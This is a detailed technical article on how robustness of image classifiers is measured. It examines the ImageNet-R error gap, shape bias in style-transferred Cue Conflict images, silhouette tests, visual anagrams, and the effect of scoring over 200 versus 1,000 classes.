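Ranking methods by gap would put adversarial training ahead of DeepAugment with AugMix, even though DeepAugment with AugMix classifies about 15 more renditions correctly in every hundred. Random guessing among the 200 classes would have a gap of zero, because its error is 99.5% on both sets.

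The gap can also mislead by growing when a network improves on both photographs and renditions. CBAM is a self-attention module, an addition that helps a network relate distant parts of an image. It lowered ResNet-50's error by 0.9 points on photographs and 0.7 on renditions, so the gap grew slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues count self-attention among the changes that hurt robustness on this test. The error rates support this for another such module, Squeeze-and-Excitation, which raised the errors of three larger networks on renditions by 0.3 to 1.6 points, but for CBAM only the wider gap supports it.

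Dividing instead of subtracting only partly solves the problem. The plain ResNet-50 keeps 39% of its photograph accuracy on renditions, the adversarially trained one 42%, and the one with DeepAugment and AugMix 51%. The best model now ranks first, but the adversarially trained network still ranks above the plain one, which is more accurate on both sets. Reporting both error rates is safer, as is comparing gaps only between networks that do about equally well on photographs. The plain ResNet-50 and the version with DeepAugment and AugMix can be compared this way, because their errors on photographs are 7.9% and 8.0%.

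### What changes along with the texture

Hendrycks and colleagues interpret these results as support for the texture hypothesis. Standard networks do badly on renditions, which have different textures from photographs, and augmentation that distorts textures recovers some of the lost accuracy. Basart writes in his thesis that ImageNet-R "emphasizes shape over texture".

The hand labels support the part about texture, because about 86% of the sampled images had flat or simplified surfaces. Whether shape is left intact is more doubtful. Artists and toymakers change several properties of an object at once, and which ones they change depends on the medium. These are typical cases, though single pictures vary:

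| Medium | Surface | Colour | Shape | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawing | Blank between the lines | None | Simplified | Usually none |
| Cartoon | Flat areas | Often realistic | Exaggerated, such as a huge head | Simple or none |
| Embroidery | Thread | Roughly realistic | Simplified | Cloth |
| Origami | Paper | That of the paper | Straight edges and flat planes | Often a table |
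| Sculpture | Stone, wood or metal | That of the material | Often realistic | A real place |
| Plush toy | Fabric, sometimes like fur | Often realistic | Rounded, with altered proportions | Often a room |

A network that relied entirely on shape could still fail on many of these pictures. If it had learned the proportions of real pigs, it might not recognize an origami pig or a cartoon pig with a head as large as its body. It could also fail when a picture is abstract and leaves out most of the detail in both shape and texture.

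A network that relied on texture could still get some renditions right. ImageNet-R includes zebras, tigers, leopards, cheetahs and dalmatians, whose stripes and spots count as texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition. Artists tend to keep these markings because they make the animals recognisable. Colour can also help, as when a cartoon strawberry is still red.

The gain from augmentation is somewhat better evidence about texture than the low baseline score, because the same study also tested the augmentations on a different kind of shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested them on shopfronts in France, where the buildings look different but the pictures are still photographs. ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7% in France. It was 59.1% with DeepAugment and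 55.4% with AugMix, so neither made much difference. The augmentations don't help with every kind of shift, and their success on ImageNet-R fits the idea that they help when surfaces and other local properties of the image change.

Those local properties include colour, contrast, sharpness and texture. DeepAugment and AugMix alter all of them, so the 10.7-point gain can't be credited to texture alone. ResNet-152 also gained 5.2 points with no change to the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that larger networks have less texture bias, but they infer this from better scores on renditions and degraded photographs and didn't separately measure which cue the networks used.

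An ImageNet-R score is good evidence of how well a network's knowledge of photographed objects carries over to other media. If two networks do equally well on photographs and one does 10 points better on renditions, the better one depends less on something that is present in photographs but not in renditions. A high score also shows that a network can often recognize objects without photographic texture, provided that it did not train on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP did much worse on renditions when they removed such pictures from its training data.

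A low score is harder to interpret because the error rate counts every mistake the same way, whatever its cause. When a network mislabels an origami pig, the cause could be the paper surface, unusual colour, folded outline, missing detail or bare table.

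## Cue conflict: the shape of one object with the texture of another

Geirhos and colleagues first tried to separate shape from texture by removing the texture. Networks recognised silhouettes much less well than people did, and the gap was even wider for edge drawings. However, the unfamiliar look of these pictures could also explain the failures.

Each Cue Conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, so a network's errors can show whether it recognised the texture. If it labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" and a cat covered in clocks "clock", it has recognised the textures. If the images only confused the network by looking strange, its errors would not be expected to match the texture from one image to the next.

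### The source pictures

The set comes from 160 photographs of objects (10 for each of the 16 categories) and 48 photographs of textures (3 per category). Geirhos and colleagues found most of them through Google's image search, with queries such as "cat white background" and "cat texture". When they found too few, they took pictures from ImageNet's validation set and whitened the background by hand if necessary. They wanted plain backgrounds for the objects because software then gives better results when it transfers a texture onto the picture.

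As with the object photographs, they kept a texture photograph only if all four networks in the study (AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) classified it correctly. If a network couldn't recognise a texture shown alone, failing to follow that texture in a combined picture would not be evidence of its preferences. People also recognised almost all the source pictures, both objects and textures.

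Combining every object with every texture would have given 7,680 pictures, too many to show one person in a single session. Geirhos and colleagues instead made five pictures for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, choosing the object and texture images at random. That gives 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 pictures, or 80 per shape category. In 80 of the 1,280, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. The researchers left these out of the analysis because the cues don't conflict, and used the other 1,200.

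On average, each object photograph appears in 8 of the pictures and each texture in about 27. The 1,200 pictures are therefore not independent tests, since one unusually recognisable texture can affect dozens of answers.

### How style transfer combines two pictures

The software uses a method for redrawing photographs in the style of famous paintings, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) introduced in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. The method relies on a VGG network already trained to recognise objects. Each filter in each layer of this network produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position in a picture. The method uses these maps to make one description of the object photograph and another of the texture photograph.

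The description of the object consists of the responses in one of the higher layers, which reflect what is in the picture and where, but not the exact pixels. Let $F_{ij}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $j$ for the new picture, and $P_{ij}$ the same response for the object photograph. The content loss measures how far apart they are:

$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}(F_{ij}-P_{ij})^2$$

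The description of the texture must ignore position, because fur is fur wherever it appears. It uses Gram matrices, tables that record how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds together:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

The sum runs over all positions $k$. Suppose one filter responds 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and another responds 1, 0 and 1. Their entry in the matrix is 1×1 + 0×0 + 2×1 = 3. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both filters leaves the entry at 3. The matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur. The style loss adds up the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the new picture and those of the texture photograph, over several layers.

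The method then builds the new picture step by step:

1. It passes the object photograph through the network and stores the higher-layer responses.
2. It passes the texture photograph through and stores the Gram matrices.
3. It starts a new picture from random noise and computes both losses for it.
4. It calculates how changing each pixel would lower the weighted sum $\alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats.

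This process keeps the network fixed and changes the pixels until the picture has roughly the content of one photograph and the texture of the other.

The match is only rough because usually no picture satisfies both demands perfectly, as Gatys and colleagues point out. The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ sets the compromise. In their examples, a ratio of 1 to 10,000 left hardly anything of the photograph, while a ratio of 1 to 10 kept the photograph clear but transferred little of the painting's style. How visible each cue is in a Cue Conflict picture therefore depends on both the settings and the pair of sources. Kim and colleagues object that one cue often dominates the other.

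"Texture" in this test also means whatever the Gram matrices carry over, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that this includes colour and some local shape. The shape cue, though, seems to depend on the larger layout. To test this, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a BagNet, limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels, on the Cue Conflict pictures themselves in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. It learned to name the texture better than the shape.

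### Ten people and 1,280 pictures

Ten people aged 20 to 29 each classified all 1,280 pictures in a dark cabin, using a chin rest. Geirhos and colleagues asked them to "click on the object category that you see" and to guess if unsure, and told them that no answer was right or wrong. In the group's experiments on pictures with a single correct answer, participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. For the cue-conflict pictures, they got a fixed hourly rate or course credit, so they had no reason to work out which cue the experimenters wanted.

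Each trial had four parts:

| Part of the trial | Duration |
|---|---|
| A square to look at | 300 ms |
| The picture | 200 ms |
| A noise pattern of the same size | 200 ms |
| A screen with 16 icons to click | 1,500 ms |

The main text of the 2018 paper gives the display time for each picture as 300 ms, while its appendix gives 200 ms. The appendix also gives a total of 2,200 ms per trial and 47 minutes for the whole set, which fits only the shorter time. At 300 ms per picture, the 1,280 trials would have taken about 49 minutes. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, supports the 200 ms figure. It reports that the display was lengthened from the 200 ms of the earlier studies to 300 ms.

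The procedure comes from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018). *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* explains the reasons for it. Standard networks process a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last, whereas later areas of the brain also send signals back to earlier ones. A short display followed by noise limits this feedback as far as such an experiment can, which makes the comparison fairer. People can reliably identify an object in an ordinary picture in less than 200 ms. The 16 icons stand for categories at the level people naturally use, such as "dog" rather than "German shepherd".

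Before the experiment, participants practised on 320 ordinary photographs and heard a low beep after each wrong answer. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so this feedback couldn't teach participants to prefer either one. The icons are a more plausible source of bias. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* raises the concern that the icons, which show the outlines of objects, may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

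The four networks classified the same pictures, with their 1,000 outputs mapped to the 16 categories.

### Calculating shape bias

Shape bias, $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, counts only the answers that match a picture's shape ($n_s$) or its texture ($n_t$). Hermann and colleagues trained several networks themselves and reported the two kinds of match separately, which makes it possible to see how much the formula leaves out:

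| Network | Matches shape | Matches texture | Matches neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 15.1% | 50.2% | 34.7% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |

For ResNet-50, the calculation is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. It excludes about 480 of the 1,200 answers, such as "bear" for a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

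Leaving these answers out makes sense for measuring a preference, because "bear" favours neither cue, but it also means that shape bias can rise without the network recognising more shapes. In another comparison by Hermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way matched the shape in 13.5% of pictures and the texture in 48.2%, a shape bias of 21.9%. A second ResNet-50, which had learned its features by predicting how far pictures had been rotated, matched the shape in 14.2% and the texture in 29.8%. Its shape bias was about 10 points higher, at 32.3%, almost entirely because it matched the texture less often.

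### People followed shape and networks followed texture

Geirhos and colleagues found these preferences:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People gave about 23 shape answers for every texture answer. ResNet-50 gave about 3.5 texture answers for every shape answer, and VGG-16 gave nearly 5. The networks had correctly classified every source picture on its own, so they differed from people in how they resolved the conflict between shape and texture.

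AlexNet came closest to people, though it is the oldest of the four networks and much less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs. A higher shape bias therefore does not guarantee better object recognition.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a preference for texture in a very deep network (ResNet-152), a densely connected one (DenseNet-121) and a very compact one (SqueezeNet). A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, showed a similar bias to one trained on ImageNet.

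Other groups have obtained similar figures for ResNet-50. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a shape bias of 21.4%, with the network choosing either the shape or the texture class for 65.8% of the pictures. The exact value depends on training. The AlexNet that Hermann and colleagues trained had a shape bias of 28.2%, nearly 15 points below that of the AlexNet in the 2018 study, although AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 ranked in the same order in both studies. A difference of a few points between two networks may therefore reflect their training more than their architecture.

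Answers that matched neither cue are common enough to cast some doubt on the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that the set has natural image statistics. They acknowledge that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. But unfamiliarity can't explain why networks favor texture over shape. Random guessing among 16 categories would match the texture 6.25% of the time, while the ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues matched it 48.4% of the time. The network matched the shape in 11.7% of pictures, less than twice the rate of guessing.

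Children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 also relied heavily on shape when Huber and colleagues showed them 240 of the pictures. Participants pointed to icons on a printed sheet and could take as long as they liked, so the adults' preference for shape is unlikely to be a product of having only 1.5 seconds to click.

### Telling people which cue to follow

People given neutral instructions may follow shape by choice or because they cannot help it. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new groups of ten people. They asked one group to ignore the textures and click on the shape, and the other to ignore the shapes and click on the texture.

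The shape group answered almost exactly as people had under neutral instructions, which suggests that people follow shape by default. The texture group still showed a substantial shape bias. Its members were also slower, with a median response time of 942 ms compared with 827 ms in the shape group. Hermann and colleagues analysed the data and found that the texture group had named the right texture in only 14.2% of cases.

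Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. Alternatively, the textures may be hard to make out once the software has wrapped them around another object. People recognised nearly all 48 texture photographs when these were shown alone, so any such difficulty must come from combining the texture with another object's shape.

A newer experiment suggests that visibility is at least part of the explanation. In a web survey, Kim and colleagues showed 22 people examples of each category, then asked them to name both the shape and the texture of Cue Conflict pictures. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%, even though the task didn't require them to suppress either cue. The human shape bias of 95.9% therefore probably reflects both a real preference for shape and the fact that people often see the shape more clearly than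 the texture.

### Preference and ability

Shape bias measures which cue determines the answer when shape and texture conflict, not how well a network could use the other cue by itself. People almost never answered by texture in the conflict pictures but could name nearly every texture when there was no competing shape. The reverse is true of networks, though less strongly. The ordinary ResNet-50 tested by Tripathi and colleagues recognised 54% of silhouettes, far more than the share of conflict pictures that such a network classifies by shape.

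Hermann and colleagues looked for shape information inside networks that classify mainly by texture. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and recorded how their later layers responded to the Cue Conflict pictures. They then trained a linear classifier to predict either the shape or the texture from these responses.

| Layer from which the classifier read | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
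| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, last convolutional block | 66.2% | 80.9% |

This ResNet-50 gave the shape as its answer for only 16.3% of the pictures, yet the linear classifier could recover the shape from its responses about four times as often. The shape became harder to recover in the layers after those in the table, which suggests that the networks lose some of this information before they answer. The linear classifier had the advantage of training on conflict pictures with the shape as the correct answer, while the network was trained only on photographs in which shape and texture agree. The classifier's success shows that the network contains this information, but not that the network uses it to recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

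## Silhouette: objects filled in with black

A silhouette has no texture, so a model can only score above chance by using the outline, but a wrong answer can have more than one cause.

### From photograph to black shape

Geirhos and colleagues made the 160 silhouettes, ten per category, from the white-background photographs that also supplied the shapes for Cue Conflict. Software first reduced each photograph to black and white areas and traced their borders. It could not distinguish light areas that should be filled in, such as a car wheel, from those that should stay white, such as the hole in a doughnut, so the researchers checked every picture and corrected errors by hand.

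Blackening an object removes its colour, its texture and every contour inside the outline. The photographs already lacked a natural background. The amount of information left depends on the category. An elephant keeps its trunk and legs, but a round clock becomes a disc and an oven becomes nearly a rectangle.

Geirhos and colleagues also made edge drawings of the same photographs. They converted each one to grey, blurred it slightly and applied the Canny edge detector, an algorithm that marks places where brightness changes sharply. The drawings consist of thin black lines and can include inner contours, such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel.

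| Version of the 160 photographs | What it keeps | People tested | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape, texture, colour | 5 | 772 ms |
| Greyscale | Shape, texture | 5 | 811 ms |
| Silhouette | Outline only | 10 | 861 ms |
| Edge drawing | Outline and some inner contours | 10 | 791 ms |

The four networks fell far behind people on silhouettes and even further behind on edge drawings. The loss of colour alone doesn't explain this, because both people and the networks did as well on greyscale photographs as on colour ones. The ResNet-50 that Tripathi and colleagues tested got 87 of the 160 silhouettes right, where random guessing would get about 10.

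People took longest to respond to silhouettes, which fits the idea that inner contours help people recognize objects. But each experiment had a small and different group of participants, so the response times are only weak evidence for this.

### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar pictures

If a network labels the silhouette of a bicycle "knife", it may never have learned what a bicycle's outline looks like. Or it may have learned the outline from photographs but respond poorly to a large area of solid black, which few training photographs contain. Either problem lowers the score in the same way.

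Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this confound, which they describe as "the large change in image statistics from natural images" to sketches. It also applies to the edge drawings, since thin lines on a white page look nothing like a photograph. The wider gap on edge drawings is therefore not clear evidence that networks are especially bad at using inner contours.

Keeping an object's outline and changing everything else can separate the two explanations. Baker, Lu and colleagues did this in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), using 40 silhouettes from the internet, half of animals and half of man-made objects. They tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, and scored it by top-5 accuracy over all 1,000 classes.

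| How the 40 outlines appeared | Correct class in VGG-19's top five |
|---|---|
| Black on white | 20 |
| Red on white | 9 |
| Filled with another object's texture | 8 |
| White on black | 7 |
| As a thin line | 3 |

The outlines are the same in every row, so a failure to learn shape can't explain the differences between rows. VGG-19 recognised at least 13 objects in black that it failed to recognise in white. A network's score on silhouettes can therefore understate what it has learned about outlines.

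Baker and colleagues suggest that black works best partly because photographs taken against a bright light contain natural silhouettes. Colour also biased some answers towards particular classes. VGG-19 recognised a black cannon, but its top five answers for the red version included "fire engine" and not "cannon". On a separate set of 40 outline drawings, its first choice was never correct, and "envelope" was among its top five for 19 of them. Baker and colleagues attribute the "envelope" answers to training photographs of white envelopes with black writing.

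A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because unfamiliarity with silhouettes is unlikely to help a network get 87 of them right. A rise in the score after a change in training is ambiguous, because the new training images may have included silhouettes. In their 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues found that models trained on more data came closer to people on silhouettes and edge drawings. They also caution that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is blurry for large proprietary datasets.

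### The precision of a score from 160 images

If a model classifies a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly, the 95% interval extends in each direction by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 75% accuracy on 160 images, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/160} \approx 0.067$, or about 7 percentage points. A model that gets 120 silhouettes right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 68% and 82%. For the ResNet-50 with 87 correct answers, the margin is about 8 points.

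This calculation assumes the pictures are a random sample of possible silhouettes, which is generous given how Geirhos and colleagues selected the photographs. Testing more people doesn't solve the problem either. Ten participants gave up to 1,600 answers, all about the same 160 pictures.

Scores for single categories are far less precise because each category has only ten images, so one image changes the score by 10 points. If a network recognises seven of the ten bears, its true accuracy on bear silhouettes could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Only a very large difference in scores would be convincing evidence that a network recognises the outline of a bear better than that of a cat.

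If two models with accuracies near 75% were each tested on a different set of 160 pictures, their scores would have to differ by about 9.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In practice, models classify the same pictures, so the comparison depends only on the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose model A gets 120 right (75%) and model B gets 128 (80%). If B recognises everything that A does and eight more, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided split less than 1% of the time. If only B is right on 19 pictures and only A is right on 11, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

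A ranking by silhouette accuracy is therefore reliable only for large gaps, unless it comes with a picture-by-picture comparison. The 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues includes 52 models, and many with adjacent ranks probably differ by only a few correctly classified pictures. Kim and colleagues describe the silhouettes and edge drawings from 2018 as small-scale material made to illustrate a point rather than to serve as a benchmark.

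### Filling the outline with another texture

Geirhos and colleagues also used the silhouettes to check that their Cue Conflict results didn't depend on style transfer. They cut each silhouette's shape out of a texture photograph from another category and left the surroundings white. For variety, they rotated each of the 48 textures by ten angles, making 480 textures. Thirty-two people each classified 160 of the resulting pictures.

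People again classified the images mostly by shape. The networks' bias toward texture was weaker than in Cue Conflict, and a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet still classified by shape more often than an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues consider these results "much more difficult to interpret" because the pictures do not clearly separate shape from texture.

The paper doesn't explain the difficulty, but the way the images are made suggests some reasons. A car-shaped piece of a bottle texture, for example, still contains whole bottles with shapes of their own. The car has lost its windows and doors but gained a crisp edge against white. The texture and shape cues both differ from those in Cue Conflict, so a weaker preference for texture could come from either change.

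The white background alone may account for part of it. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on a version of Cue Conflict without texture outside the object. Shape bias, corrected for accuracy, rose substantially across a broad range of networks. The rise was about as large as the gain from training on stylised images, although the networks were unchanged.

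Baker and colleagues made similar pictures from their 40 silhouettes, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class for 23 pictures, and a lower one for the other 17. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. A later paper by the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the experiment as showing that networks classified by texture. This overstates the result, because VGG-19's first choice matched the texture for four pictures, the shape for five, and neither for the other 31.

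### The whole outline or pieces of it

A network may classify a silhouette correctly without using the whole outline. The claw may be enough to identify a hammer, for example. Baker and colleagues suspected this because of VGG-19's mistakes. When shown a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, the network gave top answers that included "warplane" and "studio couch" rather than other four-legged animals. It also recognised more man-made objects (13 of 20) than animals (7 of 20). Baker and colleagues argue that tools and instruments often have a distinctive local curve, while animals differ more in their proportions.

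They tested the idea on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge.

| Version | Correct class in VGG-19's top five | People, after one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
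| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

VGG-19's failure on the sawtooth pictures could again be due to unfamiliarity, or to a misleading cue, since some of its answers were curly-haired dogs such as poodles. Its success on the rearranged pictures is stronger evidence because an odd appearance can't explain correct answers, and it shows that pieces of the outline were enough for the network to classify these objects.

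Six pictures and one network are too little evidence for Baker and colleagues' conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape. Rearranging the parts also lowered the average probability of the correct class by more than half, which counts against that conclusion.

*MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological experiments for neural networks, describes a later, larger test by Nicholas Baker and James Elder. The test's dataset has 40 silhouettes for each of nine animal classes. Baker and Elder cut each silhouette across the middle, mirrored one half and joined the halves into a "Frankenstein" figure. People recognised these figures much less well than the originals, but networks did about equally well on both. Doshi and colleagues point out that mirroring half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that solid black can hide subtle differences in how parts are arranged.

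Local contours may also explain some of the shape answers in Cue Conflict. Kim and colleagues treated accuracy on silhouettes as a measure of global shape and accuracy on edge drawings as a measure of local shape. Networks' shape accuracy on Cue Conflict varied mainly with their accuracy on edge drawings, and hardly with their accuracy on silhouettes.

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that can't be solved by looking at the pieces of an image separately. Each of their visual anagrams consists of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps guided by a text prompt. At each step, the model computes one correction that would make the picture more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture more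 like an elephant. The software rearranges the second correction to match the first arrangement, then applies both.

A network scores on a pair only if it gets both pictures right. One that answered "wolf" to both pictures because of their furry pieces would get one right but score zero on the pair. The test has 72 pairs. With nine possible answers for each picture, random guessing would solve 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

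| Network | Training | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets (patches of 9, 17 or 33 pixels) | ImageNet labels | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Image labels | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | Images without labels | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Images with captions | 77.78% |

The low BagNet scores show that small details, including those where two pieces meet, aren't enough to solve the pairs. The label-trained ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP ViT-B/16 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.35% and 74.96%), yet SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs. Baker and colleagues found that VGG-19 failed to use overall arrangement, but this result shows that not all networks share that failure. Training on stylised images raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score.

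Unlike silhouettes, the anagrams have inner detail, but they share the problem of unfamiliar pictures. The prompts asked for paintings in black on a grey background, and a network trained on captioned web images has probably seen more of these than one trained on ImageNet photographs. Some of the gap between SigLIP and ResNet-50 may therefore reflect familiarity with paintings.

In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing a network with itself. DINOv2 divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and exchanges information between them in a series of layers. When they let each patch draw only on patches one or two steps away, the anagram score dropped sharply, most of all in the middle layers. When they blocked those nearby patches and left the distant ones, the score hardly changed. Restricting patches to their neighbors lowered the score less in the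 ViT-B/16 trained on labels, which had solved far fewer anagrams to begin with.

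## Scoring ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R over 200 classes or 1,000

A classifier trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs, but ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each show objects from only 200 classes. Whoever scores the model has to decide what to do with the other 800 outputs. There are three options:

- Score all 1,000 outputs, so that any answer outside the 200 classes counts as an error.
- Keep only the logits of the 200 classes and take the highest (restricted scoring).
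- Give the network a new last layer with 200 outputs and train it further on photographs of those classes.

ImageNet-A was filtered with two ResNet-50s, one retrained on the 200 classes and the other a 1,000-class network scored only on those 200. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the two had similar accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes.

The two methods can differ more on shifted images, because further training changes the network and restricted scoring does not. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures of just 100 classes. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs of those classes fell from 95.6% to 93.7%, while its average accuracy on four shifted tests rose from 50.5% to 56.4%. For a ResNet-50 that had also been trained on the larger ImageNet-21K,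 the same further training lowered shifted accuracy from 53.8% to 49.9%.

### How restriction changes an answer

Suppose a network is given a line drawing of a goldfish from ImageNet-R and produces the logits below, with all other logits too low to matter. The numbers are invented, but "envelope" is a realistic mistake for a drawing on white paper.

| Class | In ImageNet-R | Logit | Probability over 1,000 classes | Probability over 200 classes |
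|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | No | 9 | 70.5% | Ignored |
| Goldfish | Yes | 8 | 26.0% | 88.1% |
| Hammerhead shark | Yes | 6 | 3.5% | 11.9% |

The network's top class is "envelope", which is wrong, over all 1,000 classes, but the same logits correctly give "goldfish" over the 200 classes. The probability of goldfish also rises from 26% to 88%, so any measurement of a model's confidence depends on the label space too. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) reports that its models had an average confidence of only 34% to 42% on ImageNet-A. The paper removed the other 800 logits before applying softmax, so these figures hold only for restricted scoring.

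Scoring over 200 classes instead of 1,000 can correct a model's errors but cannot add new ones. If goldfish has the highest logit among 1,000 classes, it also has the highest among any 200 that include it. A model's accuracy on the same images is therefore at least as high over the 200 classes as over all 1,000. The accuracy of random guessing also rises, from 0.1% to 0.5%.

Whether these extra hits should count is debatable. Calling a goldfish an envelope is a gross error, and in ordinary use nobody rules out 800 classes in advance. But some answers outside the subset are reasonable. If an ImageNet-A photograph shows a bee on a honeycomb, scoring over 1,000 classes counts "honeycomb" as an error even though a honeycomb is in the picture. Scoring over 200 classes discards both kinds of answer.

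Restricted scoring also requires the right list of outputs. ImageNet-A's classes are numbered 0 to 199 by folder, and its class 0 is stingray, but output 0 of an ImageNet network is tench, another fish. In Apple's CoreNet library, the file *imagenet a* has a lookup that converts between the two numberings. Without this conversion, even a good model scores close to zero.

### Fewer rivals and easier classes

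Going from 1,000 classes to 200 reduces the answers a model can give and changes which objects are in the test. For example, ImageNet-R includes the Yorkshire terrier but not the similar silky terrier. The set of reference photographs becomes easier without the silky terriers, and the remaining photographs of Yorkshire terriers become easier to classify because the model can no longer answer "silky terrier".

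Feuer and colleagues measured how scores change when a model has fewer classes to choose from. They made ten sets of 100 classes from ImageNet's 1,000, scored two models within each set, and averaged the results. The models were CLIP-RN50, a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50, and SWSL-RN50, a ResNet-50 trained on about a billion images. If the ten sets together cover all 1,000 classes, as the description suggests, the objects are the same as in the full test and only the number of choices changes.

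| Model | Photographs, 1,000 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Shifted images, 1,000 classes | Shifted images, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-RN50 | 59.9% | 85.2% | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| SWSL-RN50 | 83.6% | 95.2% | 68.6% | 76.1% |

The choice of classes even changes which model has the smaller drop. With 1,000 classes, accuracy falls by 16.8 points for CLIP-RN50 and 15.1 for SWSL-RN50. With 100 classes, it falls by 13.4 points for CLIP-RN50 and 19.1 for SWSL-RN50. Restricting the classes changes scores by different amounts, so it's unsafe to compare one model's drop over all 1,000 classes with another's over a restricted set.

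Feuer and colleagues suggest that CLIP gains from smaller label sets because it depends on class names. CLIP compares each picture with a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and a smaller label set leaves out some of these texts. CLIP's usual list of class names has two classes called "missile" and two called "sunglasses", and CLIP cannot separate classes whose texts are identical. ImageNet-R includes only one of the missile classes, so this problem disappears under restricted scoring.

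The kind of class can affect accuracy even when the number of classes is fixed. Feuer and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on about 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr, which scored 74.1% on 100 varied classes but only 8.6% on 100 dog breeds. Breeds look alike, but the gap also reflects the training data, since a network that learns from captions may seldom encounter a breed's name. A VGG-16 trained on ImageNet's own labels averaged 40.2% on shifted pictures of the varied classes and 43.3% on shifted pictures of the breeds, though the two sets of shifted pictures also differ in other ways.

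ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs rises from 76.1% over all of ImageNet to 92.1% on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. It is unknown how much of this rise comes from easier objects and how much from having fewer classes to choose from. Separating the two effects would require measuring the model's accuracy on photographs of the 200 classes with all 1,000 outputs available. The rise from 76.1% to that figure would come from easier objects, and the rest from having fewer classes.

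### A drop of 40 points or 56

ResNet-50's accuracy drops by 56 points, from 92.1% on ImageNet images of the 200 ImageNet-R classes to 36.1% on ImageNet-R itself. Using its 76.1% accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the reference gives a drop of only 40 points, because the two scores then cover different classes.

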